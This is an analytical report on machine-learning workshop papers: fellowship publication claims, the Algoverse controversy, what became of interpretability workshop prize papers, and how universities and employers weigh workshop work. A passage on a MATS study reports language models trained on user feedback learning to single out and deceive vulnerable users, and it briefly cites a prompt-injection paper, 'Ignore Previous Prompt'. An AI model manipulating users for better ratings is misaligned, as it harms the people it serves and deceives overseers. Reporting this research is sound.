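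To appeal, authors had to provide an online version history that showed the paper before and after its main AI edits. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. A shared online document keeps most of this evidence, which people lose if they draft offline and overwrite the file. NeurIPS expects such records to become standard, so it would help newcomers who use AI for editing to save a dated copy of the draft first.

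## What fellowships and nonprofits have published through workshops

Fellowships often advertise their participants' accepted papers. Publication counts come mostly from the programmes' own websites and alumni surveys, and few programmes count workshop papers separately from main-conference papers, so readers usually can't tell how many papers passed the main conference's harder review.

Large academic institutes count main-conference and workshop papers separately. MCML (2025), a machine-learning research centre in Munich, announced 51 papers at NeurIPS 2025, 38 in the main conference and 13 at workshops. Mila (2025), an AI institute in Montreal, reported more than 40 papers in the main conference at ICML 2025 and almost 50 at its workshops. Workshop papers can therefore make up about half of a leading institute's papers at a conference, so fellowships have no reason to be embarrassed about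 theirs.

### MATS

The most detailed figures for MATS cover an extension phase from April to July 2024, in which scholars continued projects from the ten-week main programme. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants. It reports that around 75% of these scholars published their work, counting blog posts and code as well as papers.

The retrospective is unclear about how many scholars had peer-reviewed papers. One passage says 57% of the whole cohort, or about 20 people, while the summary says 57% of those who published anything, or about 15 people. Neither passage separates workshops from main conferences, but some of the papers were probably at workshops, since many scholars planned their work around the deadline for ICML's interpretability workshop.

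MATS gives only highlights from its main summer 2024 programme, which had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. NeurIPS workshops accepted a study of manipulation and deception by language models trained on user feedback, and scholars contributed to a paper on AI safety via debate that won a best paper award at ICML.

In 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni and got 123 replies. An unsigned analysis, hosted outside MATS's website, breaks down 106 of them by cohort. Its rows add up to about 68 people (64%) who had published something since joining MATS, including about 35 (33%) who had a paper at a top-tier conference. The other 33 or so who had published may have workshop papers, preprints or journal articles. Because the results are self-reported, some people may also have counted a workshop paper as a top-tier conference paper.

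These percentages are probably too high for alumni in general. Only four people whose latest cohort was the 2024 extension replied, and all four had published, compared with around 75% of the whole cohort. An earlier survey had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2024) drew on replies from 72 people, 46% of alumni of the first four programmes.

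A table in the 2025 analysis puts 94% of the newest cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. These figures can hardly both be true, so the publication columns may also contain errors. The lower publication rates of recent cohorts are easier to explain, because these people had only just finished.

### LASR Labs and SPAR

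LASR Labs is a full-time programme in London where teams of three or four each write one paper with a supervisor. LASR Labs says all five of its 2024 papers got into NeurIPS workshops. In 2023, four of the five teams had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR, but LASR doesn't say how many at each.

By 2026 LASR Labs was advertising main-conference papers instead of workshop papers. It told applicants for summer 2026 that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort and chosen one for an oral presentation. Its next recruitment notice mentions three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025. If these are the same papers, the spring cohort wrote six. Three acceptances out of six would be impressive for short projects, but one cohort is too few to establish a trend.

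SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that pairs beginners with mentors. In autumn 2025 it had 309 mentees on 80 projects, according to a copy of the home page of Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it. The same page lists more than 800 people supported and more than 50 publications across all rounds. SPAR says that ICML and NeurIPS have accepted its participants' work, but does not say whether this was for workshops or the main conferences.

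These totals seem inconsistent with the claim in SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* that most projects result in papers. At about four mentees per project, 800 people would mean roughly 200 projects, so 50 publications would be about one for every four projects. Many of the other papers may be reports that were never submitted to a venue, or Kairos may not have updated its total.

| Programme | People | Output | Workshop acceptances | Main-conference acceptances | Who counted |
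|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, 2024 | 36 | About 75% published something | Not separated | Not separated | MATS |
| MATS alumni survey, 2025 | 106 replies | 64% published something | Not given | 33% of people, top-tier venues | Alumni |
| LASR Labs, 2023 | Not given | 5 teams | 4 teams, including any at ICLR | Not separated | LASR Labs |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | 15 to 20, from team sizes | 5 papers | 5 | None mentioned | LASR Labs |
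| LASR Labs, spring 2025 | Not given | Probably 6 papers | Not given | Probably 3 | LASR Labs |
| SPAR, all rounds | Over 800 | Over 50 publications | Not separated | Not separated | Kairos |

The rows can't be used to rank the programmes because MATS counts people and LASR counts papers. One paper by four MATS scholars would count as four successes in the MATS figure but only one under LASR's method.

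### Which papers count as independent

These claims are hard to check against workshops' lists of accepted papers, because the lists often omit affiliations. For example, NeurIPS's programme for the 2023 SoLaR workshop, organised by Anwar and colleagues, gives only the authors' names. Counting the papers that came from nonprofits or fellowships therefore requires opening each one.

Each of the 51 papers in the SoLaR programme has at least two authors, though some may well have come from independent teams. In contrast, about a quarter of submissions to the 2026 interpretability workshop had one author.

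Even with affiliations, the result would depend heavily on the counting rule. A sample from MATS shows how much. On its page for summer 2024, MATS puts one or more names, apparently those of its scholars, above each paper's full author list. For the first fourteen papers:

- At least one MATS scholar is an author of all 14.
- A MATS scholar is the first author of 10.
- MATS scholars are the only authors of none.

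One of these papers presents BatchTopK, a method for breaking a language model's activations into interpretable parts. Two scholars wrote it with Neel Nanda, whom ICML's 2024 interpretability workshop listed under Google DeepMind. It counts as a fellowship paper by first author, though including Nanda makes it partly a company paper.

The first author's affiliation is probably the best basis for counting independent papers, because in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. A paper would count as independent if that author listed a nonprofit, a fellowship or no affiliation. The count would still miss papers by fellows who list the university where they are also studying.

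A paper can also count toward both a nonprofit's total and a fellowship's, so adding the totals would count it twice. The MATS sample includes RE-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do research engineering, from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities. Only one of the paper's 23 authors appears as a MATS scholar. The sample also includes a paper co-written by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and another by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

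### A ten-week project and the conference calendar

Workshops suit fellowships partly because their deadlines fall at useful times. A fellow whose ten-week project runs from 15 June to 21 August 2026, for example, would start more than five weeks after both the main NeurIPS deadline (6 May) and the deadline for the interpretability workshop at ICML (8 May).

NeurIPS suggested a submission deadline of 29 August for its 2026 workshops, eight days after the project ends. The fellow could spend two weeks reproducing a known result, five on new experiments, and three on checks and a four-page draft. The mentor could comment on the draft in the eight days before the deadline.

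A project that isn't ready by then can go to an ICLR workshop. The suggested deadline in 2026 was 30 January, and the same date in 2027 would give the fellow 23 more weeks. The deadline for ICLR's main conference is usually around late September, which would leave only a month after the project ends to finish a full-length paper.

The August deadline may still be too early for many fellows. According to MATS, scholars in the 2024 extension felt at the end of the ten-week programme that they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. Their extension officially began on 1 April, about eight weeks before the interpretability workshop's deadline of 29 May. A typical workshop paper from that cohort may therefore have taken about eighteen weeks of work.

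MATS has since lengthened its extension. MATS's *Summer 2025* describes it as funded, lasting six to twelve months and starting about two weeks after the main programme, and gives a recent acceptance rate of roughly 80%. The fellow in the example would still have support at the January deadline.

SPAR's dates fit a different workshop, the one on interpretability. According to SPAR, its spring 2026 round ran from 16 February to 16 May, and the workshop's deadline fell eight days before the round ended. Participants could therefore work for almost twelve weeks before the deadline, though only part-time.

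Conference deadlines can also help fellows finish projects. MATS, which gives each scholar a research manager to help with planning and accountability, concluded that many scholars would benefit from scheduling their projects around these deadlines. But fellows may choose questions they can answer by the deadline, and write up projects they should have dropped.

### When programmes advertise acceptances

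A programme that advertises its total number of accepted papers has a reason to produce many small ones. Splitting one study into two papers doubles the count without adding research. Non-archival rules make it easier to raise the count, because the same paper can appear at several workshops.

A programme's incentives depend on which statistic it reports. LASR can't raise its paper count by splitting papers, because each team writes one, but it could raise its success rate by sending weak papers to workshops that accept most submissions. A programme would have much less room to improve its figures in either way if it published its submissions, rejections and acceptances at each kind of venue.

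### The Algoverse case

Algoverse is a company that mentors school and university students through AI research projects. In October 2025, it announced that NeurIPS had accepted 60 unique papers by 230 of its students, up from 7 papers the year before (Algoverse, 2025). In the announcement, the company called NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field and mentioned the universities that earlier authors went on to attend.

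The accompanying list has 63 entries under 24 headings, all of which look like workshop names and none of which is the main conference. Nine papers appear at two workshops, which leaves 54 distinct papers, so the list is either incomplete or doesn't match the headline. One of the nine has a different student as first author at each workshop.

That December, the press reported on Algoverse's founder, Kevin Zhu. Landymore writes in *AI "Research" Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*, citing an interview-based Guardian article, that Zhu claimed authorship of 113 papers that year, 89 of them at NeurIPS. Algoverse charges students $3,325 for a twelve-week online course and expects them to submit work to conferences during it.

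Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster". Farid said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to all of them, and that he couldn't carefully read 100 technical papers in a year himself. He also suspected AI tools had done most of the work. Zhu neither confirmed nor denied that AI had written the papers, but said his teams used standard tools, sometimes including language models for copy-editing.

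Two months later, *AI research boom draws scrutiny after single author claims 113 papers* (General, 2026) raised a related concern about the range of subjects, which included skin lesions, Indonesian dialects and nomadic herders in Africa. Researchers in such fields told General that each subject normally needs specialist knowledge and years of work.

Neither article mentions workshops, and that omission makes the number of NeurIPS papers look more remarkable than it is. Landymore also blames people like Zhu for the growth in NeurIPS submissions to more than 21,500. That figure is almost certainly for the main conference, whose reviewers don't handle workshop papers. Workshop volunteers did most of the work of reviewing Algoverse's papers.

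In a forum reply, Zhu says the fees pay for mentoring and computing, and compares them roughly to tuition for a master's programme. He says that many students have no realistic way into a university laboratory, and that Algoverse offers substantial financial aid. Algoverse also runs a separate AI safety fellowship, which is free because philanthropic organisations fund it. He adds that much of the paid programme's research also concerns safety. Judging by their titles, perhaps 25 of the 54 listed papers are about safety, if interpretability counts.

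Zhu agrees that the quality of publication venues is a real problem, but calls Algoverse's papers a "rounding error" in the growth of the field. That is fair for the field as a whole but less true of single workshops. Algoverse lists eight papers at the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which received 320 submissions, so the company sent at least 2.5% of them.

His other main defence is that reviewers held Algoverse's papers to the same standard as everyone else's. This is probably true, but a programme can collect many acceptances under a fair standard by submitting often. At a workshop that accepts 65% of papers, 92 submissions of ordinary quality would produce about 60 acceptances. If each paper went to two such workshops and the decisions were independent, its chance of getting into at least one would rise to 88%.

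Farid's point about authorship is harder to answer, and Zhu's forum reply doesn't address it. Zhu may have supervised the programme well, but at 113 papers a year, or about one every three days, it is hard to believe that he contributed substantially to every paper.

Workshops gave a spotlight or an oral to four of the 54 papers on Algoverse's list, so the students' work wasn't necessarily bad. One of the others, on how language models represent harmful content, also appears in *Accepted Papers* from the INTERPLAY Workshop, which covers language models' behaviour and internals. Its entry there has eight authors, including Zhu, while the entry on Algoverse's list has only four students. The students are best judged by their papers and by what they can explain about them.

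Limiting each first author to one paper would hardly affect a programme like this, because its papers mostly have different students as first authors. An annual limit on every author, like TMLR's, would affect it more.

### What participants would have published anyway

These records don't show how many papers exist because of a fellowship. Programmes choose people who already look likely to do good research, and some of those people would have published without help. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, according to the unsigned analysis of MATS data. MATS selected people again for the 2024 extension, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had secured funding.

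In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with helping them make professional connections. These answers are useful, but few people can reliably estimate what they would have done without MATS.

MATS could get better evidence from its waiting lists. In 2026 each mentor or group of mentors ranked its applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last people to get offers should be similar to the first people who missed out, so MATS could follow both groups for two years and compare how many workshop and main-conference papers each produced.

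With 100 people in each group, the comparison would measure the difference in publication rates to within about 14 percentage points. That would be enough to detect a large effect, such as 65% of one group publishing against 40% of the other, but could easily miss a small one. Some people on the waiting list would also join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over an applicant's next-best option. That is more useful to someone choosing between offers, but a funder deciding whether fellowships are worth funding at all would also need to know what happened to applicants who didn't get into any.

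## What became of papers first shown at safety workshops

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2024 gave prizes to three papers and honorable mentions to two. At least three of the five later appeared at a main conference. Two of those three were already under review there when the workshop met, so the workshop was not their first step towards publication.

### What the five prize papers found

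The first prize went to Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch for *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied how a language model represents the fact that a dog is a kind of mammal. A model stores each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. They took 957 related concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into kinds, and examined their vectors in Google's Gemma model. They found that the vector for a general concept was at right angles to the step from that concept to a more specific one.

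*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) won second prize for a way to read the information in a model's activations, the numbers it computes partway through. The team looks for inputs that produce nearly the same activation and asks what those inputs have in common. If a sentence about John's holiday and a sentence about John's dog give nearly the same activation, that activation probably records that John is the subject and not much else. Trying every sentence would take far too long, so the team trained a second model to suggest inputs and checked each one by running it through the original model. In a small model that counts letters, they saw one layer make the count more precise and the next pass it on while dropping most of the information about which letter was counted. The four authors worked at Saarland University, EPFL in Switzerland and Microsoft Research India.

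*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) won third prize. Interpretability researchers often claim to have found a circuit, a small part of a network that does one particular task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six published circuits against three strict conditions: the circuit alone should do the task as well as the whole model, the model should lose the ability without it, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. The two circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met all three. Of the four found in trained models, one met two conditions, one met one, and two met none, though all four were much better than random parts of the network. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Michigan and the nonprofit FAR.AI.

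One honorable mention went to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), a paper about sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's activations into parts in the hope that each part matches one understandable idea. It is hard to know whether they work, because nobody has a list of the ideas a language model uses. The researchers avoided this problem by using models trained on records of chess and Othello games, where they could list the right answers in advance, such as a knight being on a certain square. Three of the nine authors were MATS scholars.

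Aaron Mueller of Northeastern University and the Technion wrote the other paper alone. Researchers usually learn what a component does by changing it and watching the output. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) pointed out that this method fails when two components can each produce the answer alone. Switching off either one changes nothing, so a researcher may conclude that neither matters. He also warned that one component can affect a second, and the second can affect the answer, without the first affecting the answer.

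| Award | Paper | Next venue | Citations, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | Park and colleagues | ICLR 2025, oral | No dated count |
| Second prize | Huang and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024, main conference | No dated count |
| Third prize | Shi and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024, main conference (unconfirmed) | No dated count |
| Honorable mention | Karvonen and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024, main-conference poster | 44, probably December 2025 |
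| Honorable mention | Mueller | None known | No dated count |

### Did the workshop help, or did it only come first?

In 2024 the NeurIPS deadline for full papers was 22 May, a week before the workshop's deadline and two months before the workshop met in Vienna. Huang's and Karvonen's teams must therefore have submitted to NeurIPS before anyone at the workshop had seen their papers, so comments from the workshop came too late to shape the submissions.

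The changes between versions look small. In their workshop abstract, Huang and colleagues promised in general terms to show the method's characteristics and advantages. They later replaced this with a list of what the method can find, such as how often a token occurs, where it is, and facts about the subject of a sentence. Both versions have four case studies, so the later abstract is better written but describes no new experiments. Karvonen's team posted *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* on 31 July, four days after the workshop, and revised it on 30 October. The revision may include something they heard in Vienna, but the NeurIPS reviewers are at least as likely a source.

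Park's team is the exception, because ICLR's deadline came about two months after the workshop. Their paper also changed the most. For ICLR, they added a second model, Meta's LLaMA-3, and rebuilt the theory to cover concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. The new abstract no longer calls the structure "remarkably simple". ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation, which put it in the top 1.8% of submissions, according to Choe's page for the paper.

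The workshop may well have contributed to these changes, but adding a second model is an obvious improvement that the team could have thought of alone or an ICLR reviewer could have requested. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can check whether a reviewer asked for it, but there is no such record of conversations at a poster.

This team also seems to use workshops routinely. Park lists an earlier paper that was an oral at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop and then a poster at ICML 2024, and he presented the prize paper at a second ICML workshop that summer. The team would therefore probably have submitted to ICLR even if it had won nothing in Vienna.

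The workshop also did not visibly bring new collaborators to these papers. Park's and Huang's papers each had four authors, and neither author list changed between the workshop and conference versions. Any new collaborations that began in Vienna would show up in other papers.

The evidence that workshops made papers more visible is somewhat better. Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024) announced the second prize on 21 August, about a month before NeurIPS told authors its decisions. During that month, a job applicant could have mentioned a prize instead of a paper under review.

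### The first prize also attracted critics

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles reported in the first-prize paper would appear almost anywhere. Their post introduces that paper as the workshop's first-prize winner, so the prize probably helped attract the criticism.

The argument depends on how Park and colleagues measure angles. They don't use the model's token vectors as they are. They first apply a transformation called whitening:

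g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the vector for token y, E[γ] is the average of all the token vectors, and Cov(γ) describes how they spread around that average. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors are spread equally in every direction, which also tends to make them perpendicular to each other.

Suppose a model has only six tokens, the letters a to f, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. A meaningless category containing a, b and c can be represented by the average of their vectors, (a + b + c)/3. The step from the category to its member a is then a − (a + b + c)/3. The inner product of this step and the category vector is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so they are perpendicular. This is the geometry the prize paper found for mammals and dogs, even though the category here is meaningless.

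In their own version of this example, Golechha and colleagues add the three vectors instead of averaging them. The inner product is then 1 − 3 = −2, so their first relation fails as written. The relation holds if the vectors are averaged, and the argument is still valid.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in a large space are already nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the typical deviation is about 0.022, or a little over one degree from a right angle.

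The critics also reran the original code on cases where the pattern should not appear. Words for joy were roughly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories that each contained about a hundred unrelated objects gave pictures similar to those for the animal categories. So did animal categories in a model whose token vectors were random and untrained.

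This is a serious problem for the original plots, because readers can't tell from them whether the model learned the structure or the method produces it by default. It doesn't show that models lack such a structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead attributes the structure to how often words appear near each other in text. Its theory predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad groups of words first and finer groups later. The pattern appeared in word2vec, an older method of turning words into vectors, and in large language models. The paper calls hierarchical geometry "real and robust", but adds that it need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. That supports Park and colleagues' general idea, but not all of their specific claim.

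*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a narrower limit in Park and colleagues' method, which works only for single-token concepts and so can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The 2026 paper covers names that span several tokens and also examines a model's middle layers.

Within two years, the workshop's best paper had become a conference oral, a critique had disputed its main result, and at least two further studies had built on it. All of these publications count as citations, so a citation count alone would not show that one of them disputes the result.

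### Papers from nonprofits and fellowships

The best-known interpretability result from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop probably comes from a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research. They examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words, which together copy the name that has appeared only once.

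ICLR published the study in 2023. The conference's submission deadline was in late September 2022, more than two months before the workshop met on 9 December, so this paper too was already under review. The workshop can't have shaped the submission, but it presented the work to safety researchers before ICLR announced its decisions.

The circuit then became a standard test case and has been checked more thoroughly than most workshop papers. Two of the 2024 prize papers examined it. Huang and colleagues applied their method to its attention heads and found the same information that Redwood had inferred using a range of specially designed methods, but Shi and colleagues found that the circuit met none of their three strict conditions. These results are compatible because Redwood seems to have correctly identified what many of the parts do, while the circuit as a whole leaves out some of what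 the model uses and includes some connections the model doesn't need.

The MATS project on manipulation followed a similar path two years later. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Further safety training helped in some settings, but in others it made the manipulation subtler.

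"Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback" was one of six contributed talks at the 2024 SoLaR workshop at NeurIPS. MATS lists the paper under a more cautious title, "On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback", which suits a study that used simulated users. ICLR published the paper in 2025. The submission deadline had again passed before the December workshop, so the talk could have brought the team little more than an audience and comments for the final version.

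That summer's MATS cohort produced another of the six SoLaR talks, in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported a mostly negative result about attacks on models that take images as well as text. Two of six talks is a large share for one fellowship, and both teams spoke to an audience that had also come to hear well-known professors. Negative results are often hard to publish, so it is encouraging that the organisers gave this one a talk instead of only a poster.

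Some papers have been influential without being published anywhere beyond a workshop. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro presented "Ignore Previous Prompt", on attacks against language models, at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, and researchers who study such attacks still cite it widely. It appeared just as the subject was becoming important, when there was little else to cite. A similar paper today would compete with far more work for citations.

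Mueller's paper also seems to have no conference version, but that doesn't mean reviewers rejected one, since Mueller may never have submitted it. The paper is a good example of work that suits a workshop. It makes two conceptual points and suggests how researchers should respond, which may be all it needed to do. It has also had some influence. An ICLR 2025 paper, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, cites "Mueller, 2024", probably this paper, in a criticism of researchers' loose use of the word "counterfactual".

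### A few papers get most of the citations

Citation counts change over time and differ between databases, so they are hard to compare unless they come from one list. MATS's page for its summer 2024 cohort gives counts for its scholars' papers. The entries are dated 14 to 19 December 2025, long after many of the papers came out, so MATS probably compiled the list then. The page doesn't name the database.

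On that list, Karvonen and colleagues' paper has 44 citations, the manipulation paper has 40, and Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result has 20. The first thirty papers with a count show how to read these numbers:

| First thirty papers on MATS's list | Citations |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 (three papers) |
| Median | 17.5 |
| Mean | 37 |
| Highest | 389 |

The mean is more than twice the median because one paper, on how chat models refuse requests, has 35% of the citations. Without that paper, the mean falls to 25. Someone who judges a fellowship or workshop by its most cited paper will badly overestimate its other papers.

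All three papers shown at workshops are above the median, but this is weak evidence that workshops increase citations. Organisers had picked all three for a talk or an honorable mention, and the better papers in a cohort would probably have attracted more citations anyway. The list also covers many venues and doesn't consistently identify workshop papers, so it can't supply a comparison group.

### Why prize-winners are a poor guide to the other papers

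Prize-winning workshop papers probably often reach main conferences, because they have already impressed several specialists and conference reviewers look for many of the same things. That makes them a poor sample of workshop papers in general. Famous papers are an even worse sample, because people remember them for having succeeded.

The 2024 interpretability workshop accepted 93 papers. Three of the prize papers reached a main conference, and Mueller's apparently did not. Based on these four papers alone, the share that went on to a main conference could be anywhere from 3% (three papers) to 99% (all except Mueller's), though the true figure is surely well inside that range.

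Counting how many of the 2024 workshop's 93 papers later appeared at the three main conferences would take one person about two working days, at ten minutes per paper. Most that were going to appear there have probably done so, because the conferences completed five rounds of submissions and decisions between the workshop and the summer of 2026. The person would need to check authors' publication lists by hand, because a search for exact titles would miss papers whose titles changed, like the one on manipulation. It is unclear whether anyone has made such a count for a safety workshop.

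The count should also record whether a paper was already under review elsewhere when its authors submitted it to the workshop. Otherwise, a workshop that welcomes finished conference papers, as the 2026 interpretability workshop did, will appear to turn drafts into publications.

Even a careful count of what became of workshop papers would not show whether presenting at a workshop helps, because accepted papers differ from rejected ones in quality. The virtual posters at the 2026 interpretability workshop offer an unusually good way to find out. If the chairs kept a ranking, they could compare the papers that just got a place in the hall with those that just missed one, much as MATS could with its waiting lists. Any later difference in publications, citations or new co-authors would mostly reflect the benefit of presenting in person in Seoul. The comparison should use who was offered a place,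 not who attended, since people who can afford the trip may have other advantages.

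## Whether workshop papers count with universities, employers and funders

The main North American guidance on judging computing researchers favors papers in the main conferences and gives workshop papers no fixed value. How much a workshop paper counts therefore depends largely on who is judging its author.

### Tenure and promotion committees

The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents nearly 300 university departments, laboratories and companies in North America, and has long published recommendations on hiring and promotion. Universities don't have to follow them, but some have made them part of their formal procedures. Swarthmore College's computer science department sends the tenure committee one of the CRA's documents to explain how to judge conference papers, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

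The document that Swarthmore uses ranks conferences with rigorous peer review equal to or above journals. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) calls such conferences very competitive, citing acceptance rates below 20% as an example. ICML accepts a larger share and is certainly prestigious, so a committee shouldn't treat 20% as a threshold. The document also lists other high-impact ways to share research, including software, datasets and "early dissemination". A workshop paper could plausibly count as early dissemination, which would let it support a promotion case without replacing the main publications.

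The same group wrote longer advice for committees and managers, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025). It calls the quality of a venue "useful, but not definitive" as a measure of a paper's impact, because good venues publish some unimportant papers and weaker venues publish some good ones. It mentions that workshops on new topics now give researchers more places to publish, but it doesn't say how much weight workshop papers deserve.

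In its summary of its 2015 memo, the CRA recommends judging job candidates on their best one or two publications and tenure candidates on their best three to five. It also suggests that the field hold more meetings without published proceedings, where people could present work in progress. NeurIPS workshops broadly fit that description, so the CRA evidently thinks meetings like these are useful to researchers, whether or not committees give credit for them.

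A committee that followed this advice would give one excellent workshop paper a fair reading and ignore ten mediocre ones. Many committees probably don't have time to do this. Amato and colleagues say there are now so many papers that some peers can't fully evaluate a candidate's work, and people count publications instead. Candidates for university posts also have longer records than they used to. In 2024, 33% of new assistant professors had done a postdoc, up from 15% in 2018. Someone whose best work is a workshop paper would struggle to compete with them.

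Conference papers once needed defending too. In its 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, the CRA argued against giving credit only for journal articles. Conference papers appeared in about seven months, while journals took one to two years. Authors also presented their work to their peers, and each paper got four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal.

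Workshops are even faster than conferences, and authors also present their work to peers there. Workshops typically promise two or three reviews per paper, the same number that the Computing Research Association gave for journals in 1999. But workshop reviewers have little time and rarely discuss papers with authors. It is therefore reasonable to dismiss workshop papers because their reviews lack depth, but not because they get too few reviews.

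### Rankings that leave workshops out

ICORE, a ranking of computing conferences, explicitly limits a conference's rank to full papers in its main track, excluding short papers and satellite events, so a workshop at ICML doesn't share ICML's rank. A workshop series would also struggle to earn its own rank, because ICORE's organisers want at least five years of a conference's papers to be in Scopus, a commercial database of publications. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop began in 2024 and has no proceedings to include in Scopus.

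CSRankings, a popular website, ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at selective conferences. Its *Computer Science Rankings* includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR under machine learning. Its *FAQ Computer Science Rankings* has no rule about workshops, but the site counts only the very top conferences in each area and only papers of at least six pages, so a four-page workshop paper would be excluded for its length alone. Someone has also asked CSRankings to add the workshop proceedings of top computer-vision conferences, which suggests that it was leaving out even workshops with proceedings.

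The scoring method shows what a department gains from each kind of paper. A paper with *n* authors gives each professor among them 1/*n* of a point. For a department active in N areas, with *c*ᵢ points in area *i*, the score is

((*c*₁ + 1) × (*c*₂ + 1) × … × (*c*_N + 1))^(1/N)

Suppose a department has 8 points in machine learning and 3 in security. Its score over the two areas is √((8 + 1) × (3 + 1)) = 6. If one of its professors publishes an ICML paper with three students who never become professors, the department gains a quarter of a point in machine learning, and its score rises to √(9.25 × 4), or about 6.08. If they present the same paper only at an ICML workshop, the score stays at 6.

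One paper has a tiny effect on the ranking, but the effect always favors the main conference. A professor who cares about the ranking therefore has a reason to send a student's best work to the main conference and treat the workshop as practice.

Some departments also keep their own lists of venues. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* (2026) includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR but none of their workshops, and puts an asterisk beside each conference that CSRankings counts. The university doesn't say how it uses the AI part of the list. Having "workshop" in its name doesn't exclude a venue, since the list includes the IEEE's International Workshop on Machine Learning for Signal Processing, which is a stand-alone conference.

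### Doctoral admissions

The CRA's recommendations are about jobs and promotions, so they don't settle what doctoral applicants need. But Amato and colleagues note that in some areas of computing, a whole doctorate produces two or three papers, so it would be odd to require a main-conference paper from every applicant. In other areas, surely including machine learning, a student may publish several papers a year. Applicants to the best-known machine learning groups may therefore be competing with people who already have main-conference papers.

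Rankings probably influence admissions indirectly. CSRankings is mainly for prospective graduate students, so departments have a reason to care about their position. But it gives points only to professors, so an applicant's earlier papers add nothing to the department's score. A professor thinking about the ranking would want to know whether the applicant can help write future main-conference papers. A careful workshop paper is some evidence of that, especially if the applicant did most of the work and can explain it.

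A workshop paper may help an applicant more by leading to a reference than as a line on a CV. Independent researchers often have no supervisor to write a letter, but a mentor or co-author on a workshop paper can describe what the applicant did. A short conversation at the poster isn't enough for a useful letter, though it might start a collaboration that leads to one.

Applicants should check both the department's formal requirements and what their prospective advisors say they look for. A professor's stated preferences don't bind the rest of the admissions committee, but they may matter more than the formal rules if that professor chooses their own students.

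### AI companies and safety nonprofits

In the CRA's longer guidance, Amato and colleagues advise universities, as well as industry and nonprofit laboratories, to judge the quality and impact of the work instead of the number of papers. These are recommendations from an outside body, so they don't show how any particular AI company hires.

A workshop paper is probably worth more to a specialist employer than to a tenure committee. The head of an interpretability team can read a four-page paper in under an hour and ask the applicant about it, so its acceptance at a workshop adds little to their assessment. Acceptance matters more earlier in hiring, when a non-specialist recruiter is deciding which of several hundred applicants to interview.

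Software can also be good evidence, and several safety workshops welcome papers about tools. Amato and colleagues suggest counting downloads and users, but warn that people can write popular software without making any significant intellectual contribution. That is a serious limitation for someone applying to do research, but it matters less for an engineering job, where the employer may mainly want to know whether the applicant's code works.

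LASR Labs switched to advertising main-conference papers, which suggests that training programmes think these impress people more than workshop papers do. This is only indirect evidence about employers, since LASR was writing for applicants and may have switched because it had better results to advertise.

### Funders and fellowships

Fellowships can judge people on things other than publications. MATS, for example, relied partly on mentors' endorsements for its 2024 extension. A workshop paper could still help indirectly by giving a mentor concrete work to endorse.

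Conferences also provide a little funding through financial aid, but a workshop acceptance seems to do little for applicants. NeurIPS had a formal criterion favouring people with conference papers. The organisers of the AI4GOOD workshop advised authors not to count on their acceptance to get aid, but ICML would make that decision.

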